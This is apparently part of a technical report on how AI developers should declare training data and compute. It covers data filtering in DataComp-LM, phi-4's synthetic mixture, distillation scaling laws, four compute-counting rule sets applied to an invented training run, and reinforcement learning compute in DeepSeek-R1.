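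A declaration should give the number of unique tokens after deduplication and the number of epochs for each main source and language. For rephrased text, it should give the size of the originals and the average number of rewrites. If a developer trained on no source for more than about four epochs, and had at least a few unique tokens per parameter, it probably only needs to state this, because repetition then has little effect on loss compared with other errors in the prediction.

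The declaration needs a separate field for the deduplication method, stating whether the developer removed whole documents or only the matching passages, how long or how similar a match had to be, and whether the developer searched for matches across the entire collection or within each source separately. Without these details, an assessor cannot compare two developers' unique counts.

For heavier repetition, the developer should also declare the weight decay, the dropout and the spacing between repeats. Chai and Xiong found that training on each block of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same number of parameters, unique tokens and epochs.

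## DataComp-LM and phi-4: what the choice of data does to the same compute

Token and epoch counts show how much text a model learned from, but not which text. Developers choose their training data from a much larger supply, so two developers who spend the same compute on the same number of fresh tokens can end up with very different models.

### One recipe, many datasets

To isolate the effect of data, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) sets up a competition in which all entrants use the same training code and settings. Entrants start from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and either filter it or mix it with outside sources. The competition has five scales, from 412 million parameters and 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The paper reports 416 baseline experiments. Its main score, Core, averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is chance and 100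 is perfect.

At 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, Core ranged from 34.2 for C4, the web collection used in the repetition experiments, to 41.0 for the best filtered set. Those runs used a learning rate that later proved too low. With a better one, the same filter raised Core from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3%. Without the filter, the model's MMLU score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Both models had the same compute, parameters and training tokens.

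The filter is a simple text classifier that Li and colleagues trained to distinguish about 200,000 desirable documents from as many random web pages. They scored the pool with it and kept the top 10%. The desirable examples that worked best were instructions with answers, combined with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Using Wikipedia articles instead lowered Core from 41.0 to 35.7, and keeping 20% of the pages instead of 10% lowered it to 38.7. A developer's statement that it "filtered for quality" is therefore of little use to an assessor.

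Declaring each source's share of the training data can also mislead. In smaller runs, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a question-and-answer site. This raised the Core score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 and lowered it by 1.2 when the web text was already well filtered. Models trained on the two mixtures scored 25.9 and 29.9 respectively, although the shares were identical.

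### Scores as multiples of compute

A compute multiplier expresses such differences in FLOP. As *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) defines it, a multiplier of 2 means that one dataset gives the same performance as another for half the training compute. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on their best set, DCLM-Baseline, and on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages:

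| Training set | Tokens | Core | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

DCLM-Baseline did better than FineWeb-Edu with half the tokens, so its compute multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is at least 2. Doubling FineWeb-Edu's tokens raised the Core score by 3.2 points. If every further doubling added as much, FineWeb-Edu would need 3.2 to 4.6 times the compute to match DCLM-Baseline. The same calculation on MMLU gives 2.1 to 2.3 times. These estimates are rough because each slope comes from only two points, but the difference between them suggests that a dataset doesn't have one multiplier for all abilities.

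A larger experiment from Apple gives figures of similar size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted scaling laws to over 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. It selected web pages by their similarity to the practice examples that come with benchmarks. On ten standard benchmarks, matching the performance of models trained on the selected pages took 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times as much with the lightly filtered pool. This implies that the lightly filtered pool needed about 2.2 times as much compute as DCLM-Baseline for the same performance.

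An assessor who knew the exact parameter and token counts but nothing about the filtering could therefore misestimate effective compute by a factor of two to five.

### phi-4: a mixture made mostly of generated text

All these datasets consisted of text from the web. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe a Microsoft model that learned mainly from synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which makes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Unusually, the report gives the full mixture:

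| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

At least 55% of phi-4's training tokens were model-generated. Training made almost 14 passes over the synthetic text, but in Abdin and colleagues' trials, more passes over it helped more than fresh web pages did. That fits *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which found that a scarce source tolerates much more repetition in a mixture than when a model trains on it alone.

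The report names OpenAI's GPT-4o as phi-4's teacher. Abdin and colleagues turned passages from books, web pages and code into exercises and discussions, and had a model criticise and revise its own drafts. For each question they collected, they generated several answers and kept the most common one, dropping questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). They also ran synthetic code against tests. Checks like these can make the training text more accurate than the teacher's average answer, which may partly explain why phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two of the benchmarks below. The scores are percentages.

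| Benchmark | What it tests | phi-3, 14 billion | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 67.8 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
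| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

The smallest Llama 3.1 model used only slightly less compute than phi-4, and the refitted loss formula predicts nearly the same loss for both. But the Llama model scored 23 points lower on GPQA. Even the 405-billion-parameter Llama, with 45 times phi-4's compute, scored 5 points below phi-4. Denain found that GPQA Diamond scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate a 23-point gap corresponds to almost a hundred times the compute. That figure is rough, because Meta and Microsoft tested their models differently. But on SimpleQA, phi-4 did worse than its predecessor.

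Not all of this is due to pretraining data. Before post-training, phi-4 led phi-3 on MATH by 8.9 points, and afterwards by 35.8, though the two comparisons used different test procedures. Post-training used answers from GPT-4o and examples meant to discourage invented answers. These examples may have lowered the SimpleQA score by making the model decline more questions.

The report's trial runs are better evidence on pretraining. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. Compared with phi-3, it gained 12.1 points on HumanEval and lost 14.8 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the loss on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. Generated exercises seem to teach methods well but leave large gaps in factual knowledge, since the model can't learn a fact that no exercise mentions.

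Another set of trials compared data mixtures, training on one trillion tokens of each. A mixture that replaced the rewritten pages with ordinary web text and other synthetic data scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 4.3 points lower on HumanEval than the final mixture. The average over eight benchmarks changed by at most 0.2 points, so even a perfect prediction of that average would not have revealed either difference.

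### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", can pass on more information per token than generated text does. Ordinary pretraining gives the student only the correct next token at each position, while distillation gives it the teacher's probability for every possible token. If the text reads "she poured a cup of tea", the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" was nearly as likely as "tea" and that "gravel" was much less likely.

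Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A prediction of its performance from its own training FLOP alone would have been far too low.

How much a teacher helps depends on both models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted the student's loss as

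L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/P^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. P and D are the student's parameter and token counts, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains longer, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The factor in square brackets depends on how good the teacher is relative to the student. The law matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

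The teacher's size and training tokens affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so an assessor who knows that loss can ignore both. Beyond some point, however, lowering the teacher's loss makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate the teacher well. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) found the same reversal.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that, given enough tokens, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation, and that the number of tokens needed rises with the size of the student. When they counted the compute for training the teacher, and the teacher had only one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss. This evidence suggests that distillation mainly lets a student benefit from compute already used to train the teacher. Whether a declared total includes that compute depends on the rules.

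Distillation in post-training may add fewer new abilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) studied small student models trained on a teacher model's probabilities for the students' own answers. In all 27 comparisons, the student's accuracy in one attempt after distillation was lower than its accuracy in many attempts before distillation. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems the student had never solved before, so distillation mostly made its existing abilities more reliable.

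### Why a curve from one mixture misleads for another

The choice of data affects both the curve from compute to loss and the curve from loss to performance on particular tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determines how loss on one collection of text relates to loss on other text and on tasks, while model size, tokenizer and even large differences in architecture have limited influence. An assessor could therefore reuse a loss-to-performance curve with some confidence for a new architecture trained on the same data, but not for a familiar architecture trained on different data.

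Changing the data mixture can change the slope of the scaling curve as well as multiply effective compute by a fixed factor. One small run would be enough to correct the curve for a fixed factor, but if the slope changes, the error after that correction grows with scale. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports a case from particle physics in which a more varied and relevant pretraining mixture changed the best split of compute between parameters and data, raising the exponent for that split from about 0.48 to 0.78. Whether language models shift as much is unknown.

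Average loss reveals little about how a data mixture affects loss on a single subject. If biology makes up 1% of the test text and a developer's filtering raises the loss on biology by 0.3, the average rises by 0.003, a tenth of the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured the effect of removing training text on a subject that borders on biology. With individual tokens removed, the largest filtered model had the same loss on that subject as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. Multiple-choice scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects. Both methods became more effective with scale, so an assessor can't apply a small model's factor to a large one.

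*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered its training data to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The model's general ability was unaffected, and its knowledge of biological threats stayed low even after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to restore it. Two models with the same compute and the same general scores could therefore differ a great deal in the knowledge that matters to an assessor worried about biological weapons.

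The share of code in the training data can also change what a model does well, in a less deliberate way. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), as that share rose, models with one billion parameters did worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of an everyday scene (a correlation of −0.94), but tended to do better on a test of social situations (+0.51). Adding more data that seems suitable can also lower scores. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of the training data and held the rest fixed. The model scored highest on HumanEval when a quarter of that 30% was synthetic exercises and the rest was closely related to the target task. When all of the 30% was synthetic exercises, the model did worse than when none of it was.

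Newer scaling laws take the data mixture as an input. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits a single law to parameters, tokens and the share of each domain, and reports that it extrapolates well to mixtures outside the fit. Such a law could be used to make predictions from declared shares, but only if the declared domains contain much the same text as those in the fit. The mixing experiment in *DataComp-LM* shows that this condition can easily fail.

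### Leaked test questions as a rival explanation

A benchmark score can also rise because the training data contains test questions (contamination). If that happened here, some of the gains above would be illusory.

DataComp-LM tested for contamination by removing text that matched MMLU questions and answers from DCLM-Baseline and training again. The score went from 51.8% to 52.7%, so exact copies cannot explain the gain, though the search would have missed paraphrases. The phi-4 technical report has a stronger check for mathematics: phi-4 outscored much larger models on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after all its training data had been collected. That supports the MATH result, but the GPQA result rests on the weaker argument that GPQA's questions are original and don't appear on the web.

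*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that contamination raised their scores by similar amounts. An assessor may therefore be able to ignore contamination when ranking two models, but not when comparing a score with a fixed danger level. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and found, more worryingly, that some of the models wrote out other complete test questions with their answers. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

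Selecting data to resemble a benchmark is a harder case because no test questions leak into the training data. The Apple study selected pages using only practice examples and removed overlaps with the test questions. Models trained on these pages did best on the targeted benchmarks but were somewhat weaker more broadly, so their scores were genuine but a poor guide to their other abilities.

### What to declare about the choice of data

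The most useful single fact to declare is probably the score of a small model trained on the same data mixture. That score reflects how the data was filtered, which a list of sources can't describe. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing data and found that scores at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion. For scores at 2.8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.98. Training the 412-million-parameter model takes less than half a percent of the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

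The small model needs tests it can partly pass. Li and colleagues' models with about one billion parameters all scored near chance on MMLU under their usual scoring. The small model's result is also better for ranking datasets than for predicting a level of performance, because the best mixture changes with scale. In the Apple study, keeping the top 3% of pages was best at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the projected best at 10²³ was the top 30%. When mixture experiments fail to scale, *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes the failure to differences in repetition. A small run may use a scarce source once, while the full run repeats it many times. If the developer used distillation, a teacher that suits the large model may be too strong for the small one.

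The share of synthetic data and the name of the model that generated it are the next most valuable items to declare. Without them, an assessor would have judged phi-4 by its 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and badly underestimated its performance in mathematics and science. The declaration should also state whether the model learned from its teacher's text or its teacher's output probabilities. If it learned from the probabilities, the declaration should include the teacher's loss on a named test text. Phi-4's results against GPT-4o show that a model can outscore the one that generated its synthetic data.

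Each domain's share of the training data is less useful for predicting overall ability, but it indicates where a model departs from the average. Broad headings such as "web" or "science" are too coarse for this. For each subject that most concerns an assessor, the developer should state how much text the data contains, whether it removed any and, if so, whether it removed whole documents or individual tokens. Reporting the loss on each of these subjects separately would be better still.

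## One training run counted under four sets of rules

Distilling a model, or training it on generated text, relies on compute spent outside the model's own training run. The counting rules determine whether a declared total includes that compute and how it treats failed attempts and experiments. Four published sets of rules, applied to the same work, give totals that differ by up to a factor of 5.5.

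The comparison uses an invented example. A developer starts its main pretraining run, finds after 10²⁴ FLOP that the training has gone wrong, discards the weights and restarts from scratch. The second attempt succeeds and takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before the main run, the developer had spent 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments with smaller models and 2 × 10²⁵ on a large teacher model that it never released. The teacher generated training text for the new model, using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer kept a tenth of this text and published none of it. Reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checks, took another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

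### Four starting points

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, counts compute separately for each finished model, defined as a system that the developer has trained end to end, at least in part. If a developer joins two networks and trains them further together, they count as one model with one total. A chat model and a safety filter that never trained together count as two models, each with its own total. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or reward models (models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning).

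*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute that the developer spends upstream of the final system, including on data curation and testing, because a narrower definition lets developers hide compute. It exempts open resources that the developer got for free and work done only to reduce risks to society.

The Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues counts the computation that updates the final model's weights, and any other computation whose results are useful only for that update. It leaves out computation whose results a developer could reuse for a different model.

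The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. They define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model presents systemic risk, the provider must instead add up all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", which under the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

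The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not seem to have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. Both dates look like mistakes, because the guidelines' publication page gives 18 July 2025 and the note describes the same 10²³ criterion. The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

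| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (systemic risk) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discarded branches and failed runs | Excluded | Counted | Excluded | Failed run not named |
| Experiments | Excluded | Counted, but basic research is a grey area | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | Not named | Counted | Excluded if reusable | Counted if private, with discarded samples |
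| Training a teacher | Not named | Counted unless open and free | Excluded if the teacher is frozen | Excluded |
| Training a reward model | Not named | Counted | Excluded if the reward model is frozen | Excluded |
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Counted | Unclear | Excluded |

### Discarded work and repeated arithmetic

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include any information from them. Erben and colleagues reach the same rule by arguing that experiments advance the field in general, much as earlier research does, and that nobody adds the compute behind earlier research to a new model's total.

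The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research and failed attempts at generating data as examples. It doesn't mention an abandoned start of the main run. The abandoned weights contributed nothing to the final model, so excluding that compute seems the better reading, but a cautious provider could include it. Because the exclusion refers to humans, it is also unclear whether it applies if an AI system runs the experiments and picks the training recipe.

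Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions let developers leave substantial parts of development uncounted. But they concede that basic research is a grey area under their own rule, because a company never completely isolates its research from the development of a particular model.

The rules also disagree, though by less, on whether to count recomputed activations. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation, the Forum because it saves memory and adds nothing to capability. Casper and colleagues count every operation the hardware performs, even multiplications by zero. If the invented developer had recomputed every activation in its successful pretraining run, their count would be 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP higher for the same model, so excluding recomputation is right for prediction.

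### The Joint Research Centre's test

In doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs specific to that model, which depend on the model's current state.

The example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves for a position, and a search procedure explored how the game might continue after each one. The search produced better suggestions than the network did alone. The network trained on these suggestions, and the improved network then played more games.

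Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took about 10¹¹. Erben and colleagues call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 540, which is closer to three. Under the first question alone, the count would include less than 0.2% of the compute. The second question adds the rest, because the positions suited the network at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

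The test gives a less obvious result for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Erben and colleagues apply the test to Tülu 405B, a post-trained version of the largest Llama 3.1 model. Several models, including Tülu, answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. The developers then recorded the probability that the starting version of Tülu assigned to each answer, and used those probabilities in training.

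Erben and colleagues count the training and the recorded probabilities, which are useless to any other model. They exclude the answers and the grades because other developers could reuse them. The counted part is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's compute, and it raised an average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

But some of those answers came from Tülu itself, so they depended on its state, just as AlphaGo Zero's positions depended on the network. The two cases differ in degree, because AlphaGo Zero kept generating new positions as it improved, while the Tülu answers came from one fixed version. A developer who generates a large batch of attempts, stores them and trains on them later could argue that they are reusable data. In reinforcement learning, where generating attempts can take most of the compute, much of the declared total could depend on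 whether that argument is accepted.

The test also doesn't settle whether to count recomputation. Recomputed activations depend on the current weights and feed directly into the update, so they seem to count under both questions, but the 6PD formula that Erben and colleagues recommend for the architecture count leaves them out.

Whether compute for a teacher or reward model counts depends on how the developer uses the model. If a teacher is frozen and only supplies output probabilities during training, the compute used to run it counts, but not the compute used to train it. If two models improve each other as they train, the compute for both counts in full. The invented teacher only wrote text, which the developer could reuse for another model, so the compute used to train it and generate the text doesn't count.

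### The totals

The table gives each item in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that all four rule sets count the reinforcement learning in full, including the compute used to generate attempts, except where the lower end of a range reflects a different assumption.

| Item | Spent | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission (systemic risk) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
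| Final pretraining | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Discarded restart | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 or 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 or 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Teacher training | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments | 12 | 0 | 0 to 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 9.5 or 11 | 32 to 44 | 8 or 9.5 | 11 or 12 |

Under the Forum's definition of a model, the teacher's compute counts as zero because the teacher and the new model never trained together. The same reasoning probably excludes the synthetic data, but the brief isn't entirely clear on this.

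Reinforcement learning counts as zero under Erben and colleagues' rules because of an exemption meant to save paperwork. Providers may leave techniques out of detailed tracking if those techniques together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. Reinforcement learning uses 16% of the 9.5 × 10²⁴ total. Erben and colleagues suggest that Tülu's preference training could use this exemption even though it updates the weights, so the same should hold here. They reached 20% by rounding up the error of about 18% that remains after a provider takes the geometric mean of its hardware and architecture counts. A 20% tolerance is reasonable for a threshold but too loose for predicting capability, because post-training can add ability far out of proportion to its share of the compute.

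The European threshold of 10²⁵ falls in the middle of these totals. If the Forum's rules exclude synthetic data, the model is just below the threshold by the Forum's count and just above it by the Commission's, entirely because of the generated text. The Commission's own guidelines give two correct figures, since the narrower definition for ordinary general-purpose models yields 9.5 × 10²⁴. With a permitted error of 30%, a provider's best estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ would also be within the margin, although the exact count is 1.1 × 10²⁵.

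### Whether to count synthetic data

Developers have an obvious interest in arguing against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, and Erben and colleagues make the most detailed case. They argue that generated text keeps its value after the training run, so producing it is more like building a dataset than training a model. If this compute counted, a developer who generates text in-house would have to declare more than one who buys the same text. A regulator also can't easily tell whether a dataset contains generated text, or which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, and the compute for many of them is undisclosed.

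They also point out that the amount of compute behind each training sample varies, because a developer might keep one generated answer in ten or one in a hundred. The European Commission says that a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. In the invented run, counting every generated sample gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the figure for the kept samples alone.

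Casper and colleagues reply that exclusions change what developers do. If a rule exempts teachers, a developer can put most of its compute into a teacher and then train a small student on the teacher's output with little declared compute. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. An exemption for discarded branches widens this loophole. The invented teacher could be an abandoned attempt at the developer's flagship, and the Forum's rules would then exclude it both as a teacher and as a discarded branch.

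The Commission's rule has its own loophole. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The invented developer could publish its generated text and reduce its total from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, without changing the model. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but they noticed this problem and suggest still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for instance within six months before development began.

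But their exemption creates another odd result. If the developer had used an equally good open teacher from another company, the count would fall from at least 3.2 × 10²⁵ to at least 1.2 × 10²⁵, even though the student would be no weaker. The exemption is defensible as a rule against evasion, because everyone has access to the open teacher, but the difference of 2 × 10²⁵ does not reflect any difference in the student's ability.

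Researchers also disagree about whether to count safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt training done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques because they are often hard to separate from techniques that improve capability. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require an auditable justification for the exemption. A declaration is more useful to an assessor if it includes and labels this compute, because refusal training changes how a model behaves but may not remove the underlying ability.

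### How much compute goes to experiments

DeepSeek states in its V3 technical report that its cost figure covers only the model's official training and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It doesn't say how large the omitted part was, so nobody can work out from the report what it would take to develop such a model from scratch.

Epoch AI has estimated the proportions for a larger company, OpenAI, which it says spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. By its estimate, roughly $5 billion went to research and development, and most of the rest went to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to research, experiments and unreleased models, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models.

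These are estimates in dollars for one company in one year, and dollars don't convert neatly into FLOP, partly because small experiments often use chips less efficiently than a long training run does. Still, the invented developer's split of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for experiments and 9.5 × 10²⁴ for training the final model is not extreme. A rule that excludes experiments may well leave out more compute than it counts.

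### Predicting this model and the next one

The choice of rules can distort a prediction. Under the slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Llama families, the highest total in the table, 4.4 × 10²⁵, gives a prediction 0.20 to 0.34 capability units above the one from the lowest, 8 × 10²⁴, for the same model. Better training recipes took 8 to 14 months to raise the frontier by that much.

The best predictors for this model are the compute figures for final pretraining and reinforcement learning, listed separately, with their parameter and token counts. Adding the teacher's compute to these figures would make the prediction worse. In the distillation law of Busbridge and colleagues, the teacher's loss is the only property of the teacher that matters. Something similar is likely true of a teacher that writes training text, though phi-4's results show that even the teacher's scores don't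 strictly limit the student's. The assessor needs to know how good the teacher is, and its training FLOP measures that only indirectly.

The compute spent on generating text has the same weakness. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP produces 3.75 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 375 billion. A developer who kept half of what it generated could get the same 375 billion tokens with a fifth of the compute, but the text would probably be worse, since stricter filtering improved results in the DataComp-LM experiments. The number of tokens kept and the share rejected are both more informative than the FLOP count, which an assessor can calculate from them and the teacher's size.

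The discarded restart has no bearing on this model's ability and is worth declaring only because a cloud provider's records would include it. Someone comparing those records with the declaration would find 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining where the developer declared 8 × 10²⁴, and would need to know why. Every other excluded item that ran on the same chips would create a similar discrepancy. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which the developer describes each activity and shows how it calculated the compute. That would let a reader apply any of the four sets of rules to the same declaration.

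Experiments improved this model's training recipe, but the FLOP they used is a poor measure of the improvement. Many experiments fail, and one that used little compute can be the most valuable. A small model trained with the finished recipe would show the improvement directly.

The order of importance is almost reversed for the developer's next model. The teacher already exists, so the developer can train another student without training the teacher again. The teacher also took two and a half times as much compute as the final pretraining run, and it may be more capable than the model the developer declared. An assessor interested only in released models would miss the teacher.

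The developer could also redirect its experimental compute to training a model. If the invented developer had another 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used all of it to train one model with its current recipe, that model would get 4.6 times the 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that trained this one. The gain would be 0.18 to 0.31 units by the slopes of Ho and colleagues, before any improvement to the recipe. Developers are unlikely to stop experimenting altogether, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

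The improvement in the next recipe is harder to estimate. None of the four rule sets gives a method for converting experimental compute into efficiency gains, and Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably even for auxiliary models, which have a much more direct role in training. One experiment may also serve several later models, or none. It makes more sense for a developer to declare its total experimental compute each year than to divide it among its models.

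## DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and GPT-5: reinforcement learning compute

The invented developer spent 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, about a sixth of the compute that trained its final model. Few real developers publish such a figure, and the omission hardly mattered while post-training took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. DeepSeek has disclosed more than most developers about how it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

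### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero is the DeepSeek-V3 base model trained further with only reinforcement learning. R1 adds rounds of fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

Each of R1-Zero's training steps begins with 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each. Simple programs then score the answers. For a mathematics question, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming question it runs the code against tests. Finally, the training system changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. How strongly it pushes towards or away from an answer depends on

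advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 answers to the same question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the mean and the model learns nothing, though generating them took just as much compute.

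The value of this training therefore depends on how good the model already is. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance.

Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps. The current version of DeepSeek's paper gives 15.6% at the start and 77.9% after the full 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the answer length jumped, so part of the final score may come from longer answers.

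### Where the operations go

The formula 6PD works for pretraining because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text first, which takes a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, for every token. Training on that token takes the usual six. DeepSeek also ran a reference copy, an earlier version of the model, over each answer to stop the new version from drifting too far from it. That takes two more. With P for active parameters, the total is roughly

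C ≈ P · (2G + 2F + 6U)

where G is the number of tokens generated, F the number passed through the reference copy and U the number used for updates.

Generation doesn't necessarily account for most of the FLOP in reinforcement learning, though people often describe it that way. If the developer runs every generated token through the reference copy and trains on it, generation accounts for a fifth of the FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts the share at half, because V3's attention design makes long answers unusually compute-intensive to generate and because the estimate leaves out the reference copy. A developer that trains on only a tenth of the tokens it generates, with no reference copy, would use 77% of its FLOP on generation, and applying 6PD to the training tokens would miss all of that 77%.

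Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory for each one, so their arithmetic units are often idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining.

The programs that scored R1-Zero's answers ran outside the model. DeepSeek's system loads no model onto the chips for scoring, which can run on ordinary processors. It overlaps scoring with generation because running code is slow. Many environments, such as a simulated computer on which a model practises a task, also run outside the model. These programs and environments determine what the model learns but add almost nothing to a FLOP total.

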